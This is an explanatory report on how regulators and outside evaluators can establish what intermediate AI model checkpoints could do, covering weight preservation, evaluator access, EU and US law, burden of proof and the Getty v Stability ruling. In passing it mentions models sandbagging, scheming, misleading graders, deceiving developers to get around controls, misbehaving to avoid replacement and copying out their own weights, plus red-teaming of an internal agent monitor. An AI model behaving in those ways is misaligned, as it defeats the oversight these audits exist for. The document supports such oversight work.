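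Thorough unlearning can also leave no detectable trace of a skill inside a model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a reading of a model's internals could detect knowledge the model withheld because of its prompt or training, but after unlearning, the reading looked the same as for facts the model had never learned. If C's developer had used unlearning to remove the hazardous skill, finding no trace of it in C would be compatible with any score for B.

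A stronger trace also does not mean that the earlier model was better at the skill. Plantinga and colleagues found that in most of their language pairs, the traces were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, then slowly weakened with further training on it.

### Keeping the weights

None of these substitutes comes close to having B's weights, and storing weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $500 a year to store at roughly $20 per terabyte a month. Storing three hundred checkpoints would cost nearly $150,000 a year, and more if the developer also saved the optimizer's state, so a developer might keep only the versions that people used, those on either side of a major change in training, and a regular sample of the rest.

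In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: the value of research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave to avoid it.

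Checkpoint C clearly falls within this promise. B probably does too, since the company's staff used it, but Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or explain whether successive snapshots of one model count separately. The promise doesn't mention checkpoints that nobody deployed, which would leave out A and nearly everything between A and C. It also doesn't cover old tools and test suites.

A company can keep a model without letting outsiders test it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 from its own platforms in June 2026, and requests to retired models fail there. Apollo Research could therefore no longer use those platforms to give the final version the scheming tests it gave the early snapshot. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception. The company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users and, by request,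 to developers. It hasn't promised to do this for every model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the research case for keeping old models but objects to an unconditional promise to keep them. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines a company discovering, after releasing a model, that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons. An outsider might steal the stored weights, or the model or another AI might copy them out. He argues that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that if such a case is plausible enough, it shouldn't have made the promise at all.

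His objection is strongest for the checkpoints that investigators most want to examine. But deletion protects the public only if no other copy exists. If someone has already stolen B, testing the company's own copy is the best way to find out what the thief can do with it. One reader of Häggström's post suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it until it was deleted on a fixed date. That would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it. It would also give evaluators time to test the checkpoint with the best available methods and register the results before deletion left the logs as the main evidence.

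## What outside evaluators are given, by agreement and by law

Outside evaluators mostly work under agreements that give the company the final say on which checkpoint they get, how long they have it, and often what they can publish. Legislators have begun to limit that discretion, but much less for intermediate checkpoints than for released models.

### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists what companies and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries, but most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's own report.

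| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
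| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

These durations may not be typical, because companies did not disclose them for many other models. But a week is very little time for the fine-tuning controls and repeated trials described in earlier sections. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, build better tools or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and a second one two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

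Outsiders have tested intermediate checkpoints for years. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, as quoted by miclchen, outside testers had snapshots from different stages of training and safety work between March and June 2024. Such tests were usually meant to learn about the coming release, for which an earlier checkpoint is only a stand-in. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and its results are direct evidence of what that checkpoint could do but only indirect evidence about the model OpenAI released.

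OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company normally gives evaluators models meant for release, and allows deeper access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints, versions with fewer safety measures and some of its own test results, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

METR also relied partly on a checklist of assertions that OpenAI answered. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. An evaluator can't check a statement like this, but it reveals none of the company's secrets, and a specific claim makes it easier to hold the company accountable later than if it had said nothing. A developer could make a similar statement about checkpoints, for example that no checkpoint its staff had used scored more than five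 points above the one it gave the evaluator.

For some tests, outsiders review the company's work instead of repeating it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate the worst an attacker could make them do. Few organisations have the equipment for that, so OpenAI shared its methods and transcripts with outside assessors over several weeks and changed the final procedure after their comments. Such a review can reveal a weak elicitation method, but the assessors still depend on the company to run the tests and report them honestly.

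### From a few days' testing to employee-level access

METR has gradually obtained more of AI companies' internal evidence. For its 2025 review of a pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. It then ran two broader risk assessment exercises, which it dates to February–March and August–October 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

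This kind of access lets evaluators dispute a company's reasoning as well as its scores. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. One objection in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is that Anthropic relied on a survey about use of the model that was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk.

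In October 2026, Anthropic announced broader access for the outside evaluator METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague, and that the company thinks outside evaluators need to know how it trained its models. If Anthropic's risk assessors can load an archived checkpoint, METR's team presumably can too.

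Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

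OpenAI's contracts are stricter about unreleased checkpoints. In excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes unreleased models, their snapshots and anything a tester produces by using them. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from the generally available version of a model, but requires written approval for results from any other version. If an evaluator tested both B and C under those terms and the company released only C, the evaluator could publish the results for C but would still need approval to publish those for B. The same excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and a company might well argue that an old checkpoint's abilities are a trade secret.

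Payment and the choice of evaluator also affect how far outsiders can trust the results. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and promises that payment never depends on the result. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's work. Accenture is a consultancy with which Anthropic already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has objected to evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

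### Testing checkpoints, inspecting data and reviewing decisions

Evaluators with access to a whole training run still have to decide what to examine. Meinke thinks scheming may be visible only partway through training. He wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions, which he calls checkpoint evaluations, data inspections and process reviews.

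In the simplest checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Developers could start this immediately. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer tested the right checkpoint and returned every run, and can't follow up on an unexpected answer without sending another set of tests. Meinke therefore prefers tests that the evaluator runs on the checkpoints through a programming interface. If B wrote something suspicious about its grader, the evaluator could immediately change the prompt to see whether the remark meant anything.

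Checkpoint evaluations show how a model behaves in the evaluator's tests, but not what it did during training or whether training rewarded that behavior. An evaluator can learn both by inspecting the demonstrations, the reinforcement-learning tasks and graders, and the model's recorded attempts. This inspection can also show where a habit came from. If one faulty dataset taught B to mislead its graders, the developer can remove that dataset, but if the habit arose from slight pressure across hundreds of tasks, it will be harder to fix and may return in the next model.

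Meinke's impression is that developers' staff usually trace bad behavior to a local fault, and he worries that they are under pressure to reach that conclusion. Anthropic's experience suggests that general inspections may find little. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its published principles for Claude, found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, and stopped running the check routinely. However, the check was meant to find egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. An outsider looking for the cause of a particular change between two checkpoints might have more success.

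A process review examines how the developer responded to problems during training. Each time the developer changes course, it records what it saw and what it did, such as repairing a grader and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, or adding examples of better behavior. This log would show outsiders how many remedies the developer tried. Meinke expects developers to share it more readily than training data. The log would be hard to interpret, though, because nobody yet knows how many rounds of correction are too many.

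He sees one practical advantage over testing before release. Evaluators can assess a training run while it is still going on, whereas testing the final model delays its release. The main obstacle is that companies have little reason to grant such access until outsiders have shown they can use it well, and outsiders can't develop that skill without it.

### Secrets on both sides

Much of what evaluators would see is commercially valuable, but how much of it would have to leak to help a competitor varies. Meinke calls information *diffuse* if it is valuable only in bulk, like a training dataset or a large collection of a model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. *Concentrated* information, such as a new training method, fits in a sentence or two.

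If evaluators work on the company's computers and can send out only 10 megabytes a day, copying a 10-terabyte dataset would take them a million days. But a description of the training method would fit in one email, or an evaluator could memorize it. A limit on data transfers therefore protects large files well but hardly protects secrets that can be described briefly. For those, companies mostly rely on nondisclosure agreements.

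Meinke suggests starting with material that would do less damage if it leaked. A developer and an evaluator could choose two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently and examine only the data used between them. They could practise on an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. The evaluator could also send instructions for an automated reader. The developer would run it on the data and return only the scores and perhaps a few of the highest-scoring examples. The first two suggestions suit inquiries into the past especially well, because someone who asks why B behaved as it did in March needs a short stretch of an old run.

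Evaluators have secrets too. In Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, the authors point out that a developer who sees an evaluator's questions could train on them, accidentally or deliberately, and make the test worthless for later models. They define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

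P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

P_E, the evaluator's secrets, and R_M, the owner's needs, are defined the same way. The privacy problem is *mutual* if P_E and R_M also overlap.

A developer that runs an evaluator's tests itself may see the hidden questions. If it won't hand over its checkpoints, it has to run the evaluator's code on them. It will want to read that code before running it next to its most valuable files, and the code may contain the questions. Tests through the company's programming interface have a similar weakness, since the questions pass through the company's servers. OpenAI says it has offered some evaluators an arrangement in which it retains none of their data. Bucknall and colleagues find that methods for secure evaluation rarely address the evaluator's privacy. Sealed computing environments like those described in the previous section could protect both sides, though Charnock and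 colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

A company could show evaluators its safest version of a model and sell its most useful one, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the company built it. Anthropic reports a prototype that could support this by checking whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal model traffic. It developed these measures to detect tampering by intruders, but similar signatures could show an investigator which checkpoint produced a logged response, if the investigator trusts the company's signing system.

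### How much access is appropriate?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It allows three standards of what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard, and each level includes the access below it.

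| Level | Access to the model | What evaluators could do with checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read their reasoning, switch filters on and off | Try better prompts and many attempts |
| AL2, state of the art | Fine-tune on their own data, see token probabilities, change sampling settings | Run the fine-tuning controls that separate eliciting a skill from teaching it |
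| AL3, more innovative | Read and change internal activity, fine-tune with their own training objective | Use probes and damp signs of test awareness |

Charnock and colleagues include intermediate checkpoints in the lowest level, which they regard as the minimum under the Code. The Code requires companies, after release, to give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably have checkpoints and other variants before release too. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and a company could reply that a helpful-only copy of the final model meets the requirement without any earlier checkpoint.

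The levels also cover less of the training run than Meinke's proposals do. Even AL3, which includes a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them, doesn't list the model's recorded attempts during reinforcement learning or a log of the developer's decisions. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine B's weights thoroughly and still not know what the company changed between B and C.

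All three levels give evaluators at least 20 working days, the period the Code describes as appropriate for most risks and methods. Most of the windows in the earlier table are far shorter. GPT-5's window comes closest, since METR received a checkpoint four weeks before the release, which is 20 working days if its access lasted until then. Charnock and colleagues note that the company may keep training the model during longer tests, so the evaluators end up with results for an outdated version. This is a problem only for predicting how the released model will behave.

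Because more access doesn't automatically justify more confidence, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* for how much an audit can establish. At the lowest of its four levels, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet perform such an audit. This limit would matter a great deal in a dispute over an old checkpoint, because the company holds the weights, the logs and the record of which version its staff used.

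### The model that the February report left out

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. The same day, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, and Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A critic asked whether it should also have covered Mythos Preview.

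Under the policy, a Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed when the report comes out. It also covers models in internal use when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". The critic thought that Mythos Preview clearly posed such risks, but conceded that Anthropic might not yet have known this on the first day. Another commenter was less forgiving, pointing out that Anthropic's system card refers to "very significant capabilities progress" that the company observed during training.

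Some people suspected that Anthropic chose the date to keep the model out of the report. One reply was that waiting another day before giving staff the model would have been simpler, since doing both on 24 February left it unclear which came first. This is a good argument against deliberate timing, but it doesn't explain why the report left the model out.

The wording favors Anthropic, because the duty to cover an internal model begins only when Anthropic determines that the model poses extra risk. If it hadn't determined that by 24 February, it didn't break the rule. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk, which supports that reading. But this kind of rule works worst when a company underestimates a new model, which is when an outside check would be most useful. The rule would not depend on the company's judgment of the risk if it applied whenever staff began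 using a model that scored well above every public one.

Goals that Anthropic had set five days earlier also show that it planned to use some models before it had finished assessing them. According to Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an alignment audit is complete, provided the audit follows within a reasonable time. Future Risk Reports would examine those decisions. Anthropic later published a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview, but METR said its review of the February report didn't apply to that model. In October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal that contained this commitment, saying that it was reconsidering which goals were most effective. This illustrates how easily a company can change a voluntary promise, although Anthropic continues to publish alignment assessments.

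### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to document how they trained and tested those models, and to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and includes the company's later training. Checkpoints A, B and C would therefore be stages of one model, and the duty to assess its risks would begin well before C was released. That duty doesn't require the company to test every checkpoint. If the company used a model only internally and never placed any version on the market, the Act might not apply.

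Companies that sign the more detailed Code of Practice agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of training, and fuller ones before release. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The companies agree to keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. This could preserve B's test scores, but it doesn't require anyone to keep B's weights.

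The Commission has stronger powers than private evaluators. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. If B and C are stages of the same model, the Commission could argue that this power extends to an archived copy of B, but the company could not provide B if it had deleted it.

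California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they review catastrophic risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

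Under this law, B matters even if the company never releases it, because its staff used it. A probably doesn't, since nobody outside the training team used it. A checkpoint from early in pretraining might not count as a covered model. If a full run takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through took only 3 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

SB 53 gives outsiders no right to test any checkpoint. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and, when they release a model, report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years, but they don't have to keep weights.

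New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to the Californian law, so it should affect B in much the same way and have little effect on A. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

These incident reports could be useful evidence about old checkpoints. California's definition of a serious incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If B did that while the company's staff were using it, the company would have to tell the state within days. Investigators would then have a dated official record of the deception, even if the company later deleted B's weights.

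## Who should have to prove what

Even with all the records described so far, a regulator may be unable to tell whether checkpoint B could have carried out a cyberattack in March. The regulator still has to make a decision, and in that case the party with the burden of proof loses.

### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers separate several rules that people often lump together as the burden of proof. The *duty to produce evidence* determines who has to give the decision-maker evidence. A developer with this duty might have to hand over B's test scores, and would lose the point if it handed over nothing. The *duty to persuade* determines who loses if the decision-maker has seen all the evidence and is still unsure. A developer can have the first duty without the second, in which case it would open its records and the evaluator would have to use them to convince the regulator.

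The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker has to be. In an English civil case, the party with the duty to persuade has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts require much greater certainty. A *rebuttable presumption* is a rule that if one fact is shown, another is treated as true until somebody disproves it. For example, a rule might presume that B had an ability if a checkpoint saved 20 steps later had it, unless the developer shows otherwise.

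"The burden should be on developers" could mean that developers must keep their records and hand them over, which is fairly easy. It could also mean that they must prove with near-certainty that a model is harmless, which may be impossible.

### What a null result leaves

Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that B had a dangerous ability. Their test would detect the ability 60% of the time if B had it, and never gives a false alarm. B fails the test. The remaining chance that it had the ability is

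0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

If a checkpoint has a 10% chance of having the ability, and a test that detects the ability 95% of the time doesn't find it, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%.

If the evaluators have to show that B more likely than not had the ability, the developer wins with either test. If the developer has to show with 99% confidence that B lacked it, the developer loses with the weaker test and wins with the stronger one. If it only has to show this with 95% confidence, it wins with both tests. The standard of proof can therefore matter as much as who has to meet it.

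If a checkpoint has a 4.3% chance of having the ability, then about 43 of 1,000 checkpoints with the same history would have it, and nobody could tell which ones. Clearing all 1,000 would expose the public to those 43, while restricting them all would burden developers with 957 unnecessary restrictions.

Restricting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, where p is the remaining chance that the danger is real, M is the harm from missing it and R is the harm from a needless restriction. M therefore has to be more than 22.5 times R with the weaker test, and more than 180 times R with the stronger one.

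The 60% is an estimate, which evaluators could obtain by trying their procedure on models with planted skills, such as the password-locked models described earlier. If a developer reports a null result without such an estimate, readers can't judge how strong the evidence is. The developer also has little reason to look for a better test if an inconclusive result is enough to clear its model.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

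Developers hold the weights, the logs and the training records. Only the company's staff used B, so outsiders have almost no other evidence. This argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is weaker for openly published models, which anyone can test, and for attacks where the victim has its own logs. It also supports a duty to produce evidence more than a duty to persuade, because a developer loses most of its advantage once it has handed everything over.

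Developers can usually produce the evidence at the lowest cost, too. They can store B's weights for a few hundred dollars a year and already have the software to run it. Once they delete the weights, an outsider may be unable to recreate them at any price. But evaluators sometimes know more about the danger. A biosecurity group may know which laboratory steps defeat most amateurs, so it makes sense for that group to explain why its test tasks matter.

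If evaluators have to prove everything, a developer may also benefit from having no evidence. Suppose one company thoroughly tests an earlier checkpoint, archives it and records that it completed 35% of the hazardous tasks, while another runs no tests and deletes its checkpoints. The second company is harder to criticize, even though the public knows less about its models. Putting the burden of proof on developers removes this advantage.

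The remaining argument is that missing a danger may do far more harm than delaying a product. This is the main reason to give developers the duty to persuade as well as the duty to produce evidence. Its strength depends on the decision. A company that is about to release C can wait for better evidence, at the cost of some revenue. If the question is whether B could have done something in March, there is no release to delay, and a wrong answer may mean blaming a company for an attack that its model couldn't have carried out. Missing a danger could again be the worse mistake if a thief has B's weights or the company plans to train B further.

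Supporters often compare AI with medicines. A drug company has to convince the regulator that its product is acceptable before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful. Critics reply that drug regulators have sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Some critics prefer aviation as the example to follow, since the public rarely complains that aircraft rules are too strict.

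### What a safety case has to show

Developers could meet the burden with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. An intermediate checkpoint could therefore have its own safety case.

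But a safety case for B might not establish what B could do. The company could argue that B lacked the hazardous skill, or that B was safe enough for staff to use because it ran without internet access and a monitor checked every action. The second argument could be sound even if B was a capable attacker, and a company that relied on it might never measure the skill. A regulator who wants evidence about past abilities would have to require capability tests as well.

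Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule that includes most of the details this kind of duty needs. Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, leaving out anything that would show attackers a new way to cause harm. Outside experts would judge the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts thought the assumptions very likely to hold. Developers could still run tests whose assumptions they couldn't justify, but couldn't cite the results as evidence of safety.

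One of these assumptions is that warning signs will appear early enough for a developer's periodic tests during training to catch them before the dangerous ability develops. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can robustly justify this yet, since the signs and the ability might appear together. Under their rule, clean tests of A and of a much later checkpoint would not be enough to clear B.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

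Critics object that nobody can prove a model safe, so a rule requiring proof would in effect ban development. They argue that such a rule makes sense where engineers already know which designs are safe, because it pushes companies towards those designs. Nobody has that knowledge about advanced AI. Barnett and Thiergart's own analysis supports part of the objection. They say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumption that tests have brought out everything a model could do by itself. If nobody can justify that assumption, and development must stop without a justification, then the rule would ban development of the most advanced systems, as the critics say.

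One reply is to accept this result. Supporters of a strict rule see nothing unfair in making a developer wait if it can't give good reasons to think that its model won't cause a catastrophe.

Others would lower the standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer could meet the standard even if a small chance of danger remained. The developer could also use other evidence, such as details of the training process or strong containment. The lower standard answers the critics where evaluators can measure the remaining risk, as they can for many kinds of human misuse. It helps less with a model that may be sandbagging, because nobody knows how often the test would detect that.

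A milder proposal is to speak of a "burden of evidence". In practice, a developer might report that it spent a certain amount trying to make the model misbehave and found nothing. The developer should also report how often the same search finds skills that researchers have deliberately hidden in similar models, because the amount spent doesn't establish how likely the search was to succeed.

### Who pays, and who might abuse the rule

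A full safety case has large fixed costs. If a safety case costs $2 million, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. Small developers might leave the field or depend on large companies for their models. Strict rules could also slow a careful company while a less careful one, perhaps in another country, gets ahead.

Legislators can exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does through its compute and revenue thresholds. They can also make the duty depend on what a model can do, so that a company whose model fails basic tests of the skill has to write very little. Neither remedy is perfect. A small company could fine-tune a strong open model into a dangerous one for very little money. It would be sensible to require basic records from everybody, since keeping them costs little, and a full safety case only from developers of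 the most capable models.

The argument about careful companies is stronger. A national rule can't bind a foreign competitor, whoever has the burden of proof. But this is true of every costly precaution, so the argument supports international agreement at least as much as it supports a weaker rule.

Evaluators have incentives too. Those who depend on a developer's money or goodwill may be lenient, while those who depend on attention or donations may prefer alarming results. A competitor might even hire an evaluator to keep a rival busy. If an accusation alone obliged the developer to prove B harmless, an accuser could create a lot of work for the developer with little effort.

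An honest evaluator who tries many elicitation methods can find false evidence of a skill. Suppose the earlier checkpoint lacks the skill, but each of 50 independent methods has a 5% chance of producing a passing score by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Evaluators should therefore disclose every method they tried and repeat any success on new tasks. Developers should disclose all their own tests too, since they may be tempted to report only those the checkpoint failed.

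### Sharing the burden

The evaluator and the developer can divide the work of proof. The evaluator first presents a plausible case that B had the ability. It might offer a log from the time, a high score from a neighbouring checkpoint, or an account of damage that B could have caused. The developer must then answer with specific records, such as B's test results, the training log and, if it still has them, the weights. If the records are complete, the evaluator still has to persuade the decision-maker that B had the ability. If the developer withholds them without a good reason, the decision-maker may draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that they would have hurt the developer's case.

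How much can silence establish? Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance that B had the ability. A developer with damaging records would fail to produce them 80% of the time. One with harmless records would fail 20% of the time, because it had lost them or wanted to protect trade secrets. After the developer fails to produce them, the chance rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

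That would be enough on the balance of probabilities. If the chance had started at 10%, it would have risen only to about 31%, so silence alone wouldn't have been enough. This is a good reason to require a plausible case first.

The inference also depends on how often innocent companies lose their records. If developers with harmless records failed to produce them 60% of the time, the chance in the first example would rise only from 30% to 36%. Adverse inferences therefore work much better when the law already requires everyone to keep the records. Deleting B in a routine clean-up, years before anyone complained and with no duty to keep it, is little evidence of guilt, but deleting it the day after an investigator called is considerable evidence.

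The difficult part is setting the first threshold. If outsiders must show that B probably had the ability before they can see any records, they will often fail, because the evidence would be in those records. But if they need only a suspicion, they could go through any company's files. The threshold should be a probability well below 50%, and it could vary with the request. Asking for one old test score should require less justification than asking for a month's access to the weights.

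### Who should prove that training revealed an ability?

Fine-tuning creates a problem for any rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. An evaluator could train a checkpoint until it has a hazardous skill, then accuse the developer of building a dangerous base model. The developer would have to show that the checkpoint lacked the skill before that training, even though the evaluator designed the training.

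It seems fair for whoever carried out the training to account for it. Evaluators who fine-tuned A know which examples they used and can run the controls described earlier, such as training on unrelated data, so they should have to show that the training revealed a skill A already had. The developer knows what data and rewards it used in its own post-training between A and B. If it claims that this training created B's skill from nothing, it should have to produce those records.

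Some results will remain unclear even then, as in the earlier case where A reached 24% after 50 relevant examples but didn't improve with unrelated ones. An evaluator who had to prove that A already had the skill would probably fail. The evaluator could still prove that anyone with A's weights and 50 such examples could get 24%, which is what matters to someone worried about stolen weights. Regulators can avoid many of these disputes by writing the elicitation budget into the rule.

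### What an English court required of Getty

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice had to determine what several past versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator associated with Stability AI, had produced. Getty Images sells photographs and puts a "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark on the unlicensed copies on its websites. Stable Diffusion had been trained on many of these copies and sometimes put similar watermarks on its pictures, which Getty said infringed its trade marks.

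Both sides agreed that Getty had the burden of proof. It had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that each version of the model had generated at least one image in the United Kingdom with each kind of watermark. Proving this for one version was not enough to prove it for the others, because they had different training data and filters.

Getty collected 26 pictures with its watermark from the internet and elsewhere, but could identify which model version had made the picture in only six cases. It attributed one of the six, a drawing of a "steampunk musician", to Stable Diffusion XL. The picture dated from 4 March 2023, more than a month before the first public version of that model. It came from an internal Stability chat in which someone suggested going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming training on data without watermarks. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that a version still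 in development had made the picture, so it was no evidence about the weights that Stability later released. It would have been direct evidence in a dispute about the development version.

She filled some gaps by inference. Several iStock pictures were from August and October 2022, so she concluded that one of the early versions in the case had made them. She refused to draw that conclusion about a picture from the day after the August ones, because the person who reported it had also mentioned two rival image generators.

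Getty also ran experiments with prompts chosen to bring out watermarks, and versions 1.2 to 2.1 produced them. The two newest versions produced none in 2,600 attempts, although separate experiments yielded one watermarked picture from Stable Diffusion XL and three from version 1.6. Stability's expert accepted the experiments as "a proof of existence", meaning that they showed watermarks were possible. Both sides agreed that this was not enough and that the prompts had to resemble what real users typed. The experiments were only a first step because the legal question was what the models had done.

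Stability's null results were no more convincing. It ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through each of four versions, with 4,000 requests per version, and got no watermarks. By the rule for zero successes, up to about 0.3% of such prompts could still yield a watermark. A million prompts could therefore produce about 3,000 watermarked pictures, and Getty needed only one. The experiment also found no watermarks in version 1.4, which belongs to a family of models that Stability admitted produced them to a "non-trivial" extent, so it evidently wasn't very sensitive. Smith considered it of extremely limited value for estimating how often watermarks occur.

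She found for Getty on some versions by combining indirect evidence. A real user of version 1.5, which was not part of the dispute, had added the words "news photo" to a prompt and got a watermark. In experiments, the phrase could also produce watermarks in other versions. The experts' evidence suggested that people like to reuse phrases that make pictures look realistic. She therefore thought it more likely than not that someone in the United Kingdom had used the phrase with versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 and got a Getty watermark.

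This kind of reasoning works because many small chances add up. If people had used the phrase 2,000 times and each use had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a watermark, the chance of at least one watermark would be about 86%. Those numbers are invented, and the judge made no such calculation. An 86% chance would easily meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court found infringement based on likely confusion for the version 1 models and version 2.1. It found none for Stable Diffusion XL or version 1.6, because there was no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had generated a watermark with them in real use. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Smith, the judge, called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and said she could not determine that infringement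 was widespread.

### Missing witnesses and missing records

Getty also asked for an adverse inference on whether Stability was responsible for releasing the version 1 models on two public websites. It wanted the court to hold against Stability the absence of a witness who had worked on the company's computing infrastructure. Smith accepted that he would probably have had relevant evidence. She said an inference might have been appropriate if Getty had first established a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answered it. But the documents weighed against Getty's case, so she drew none. This approach resembles the divided rule above, with a fairly demanding first step.

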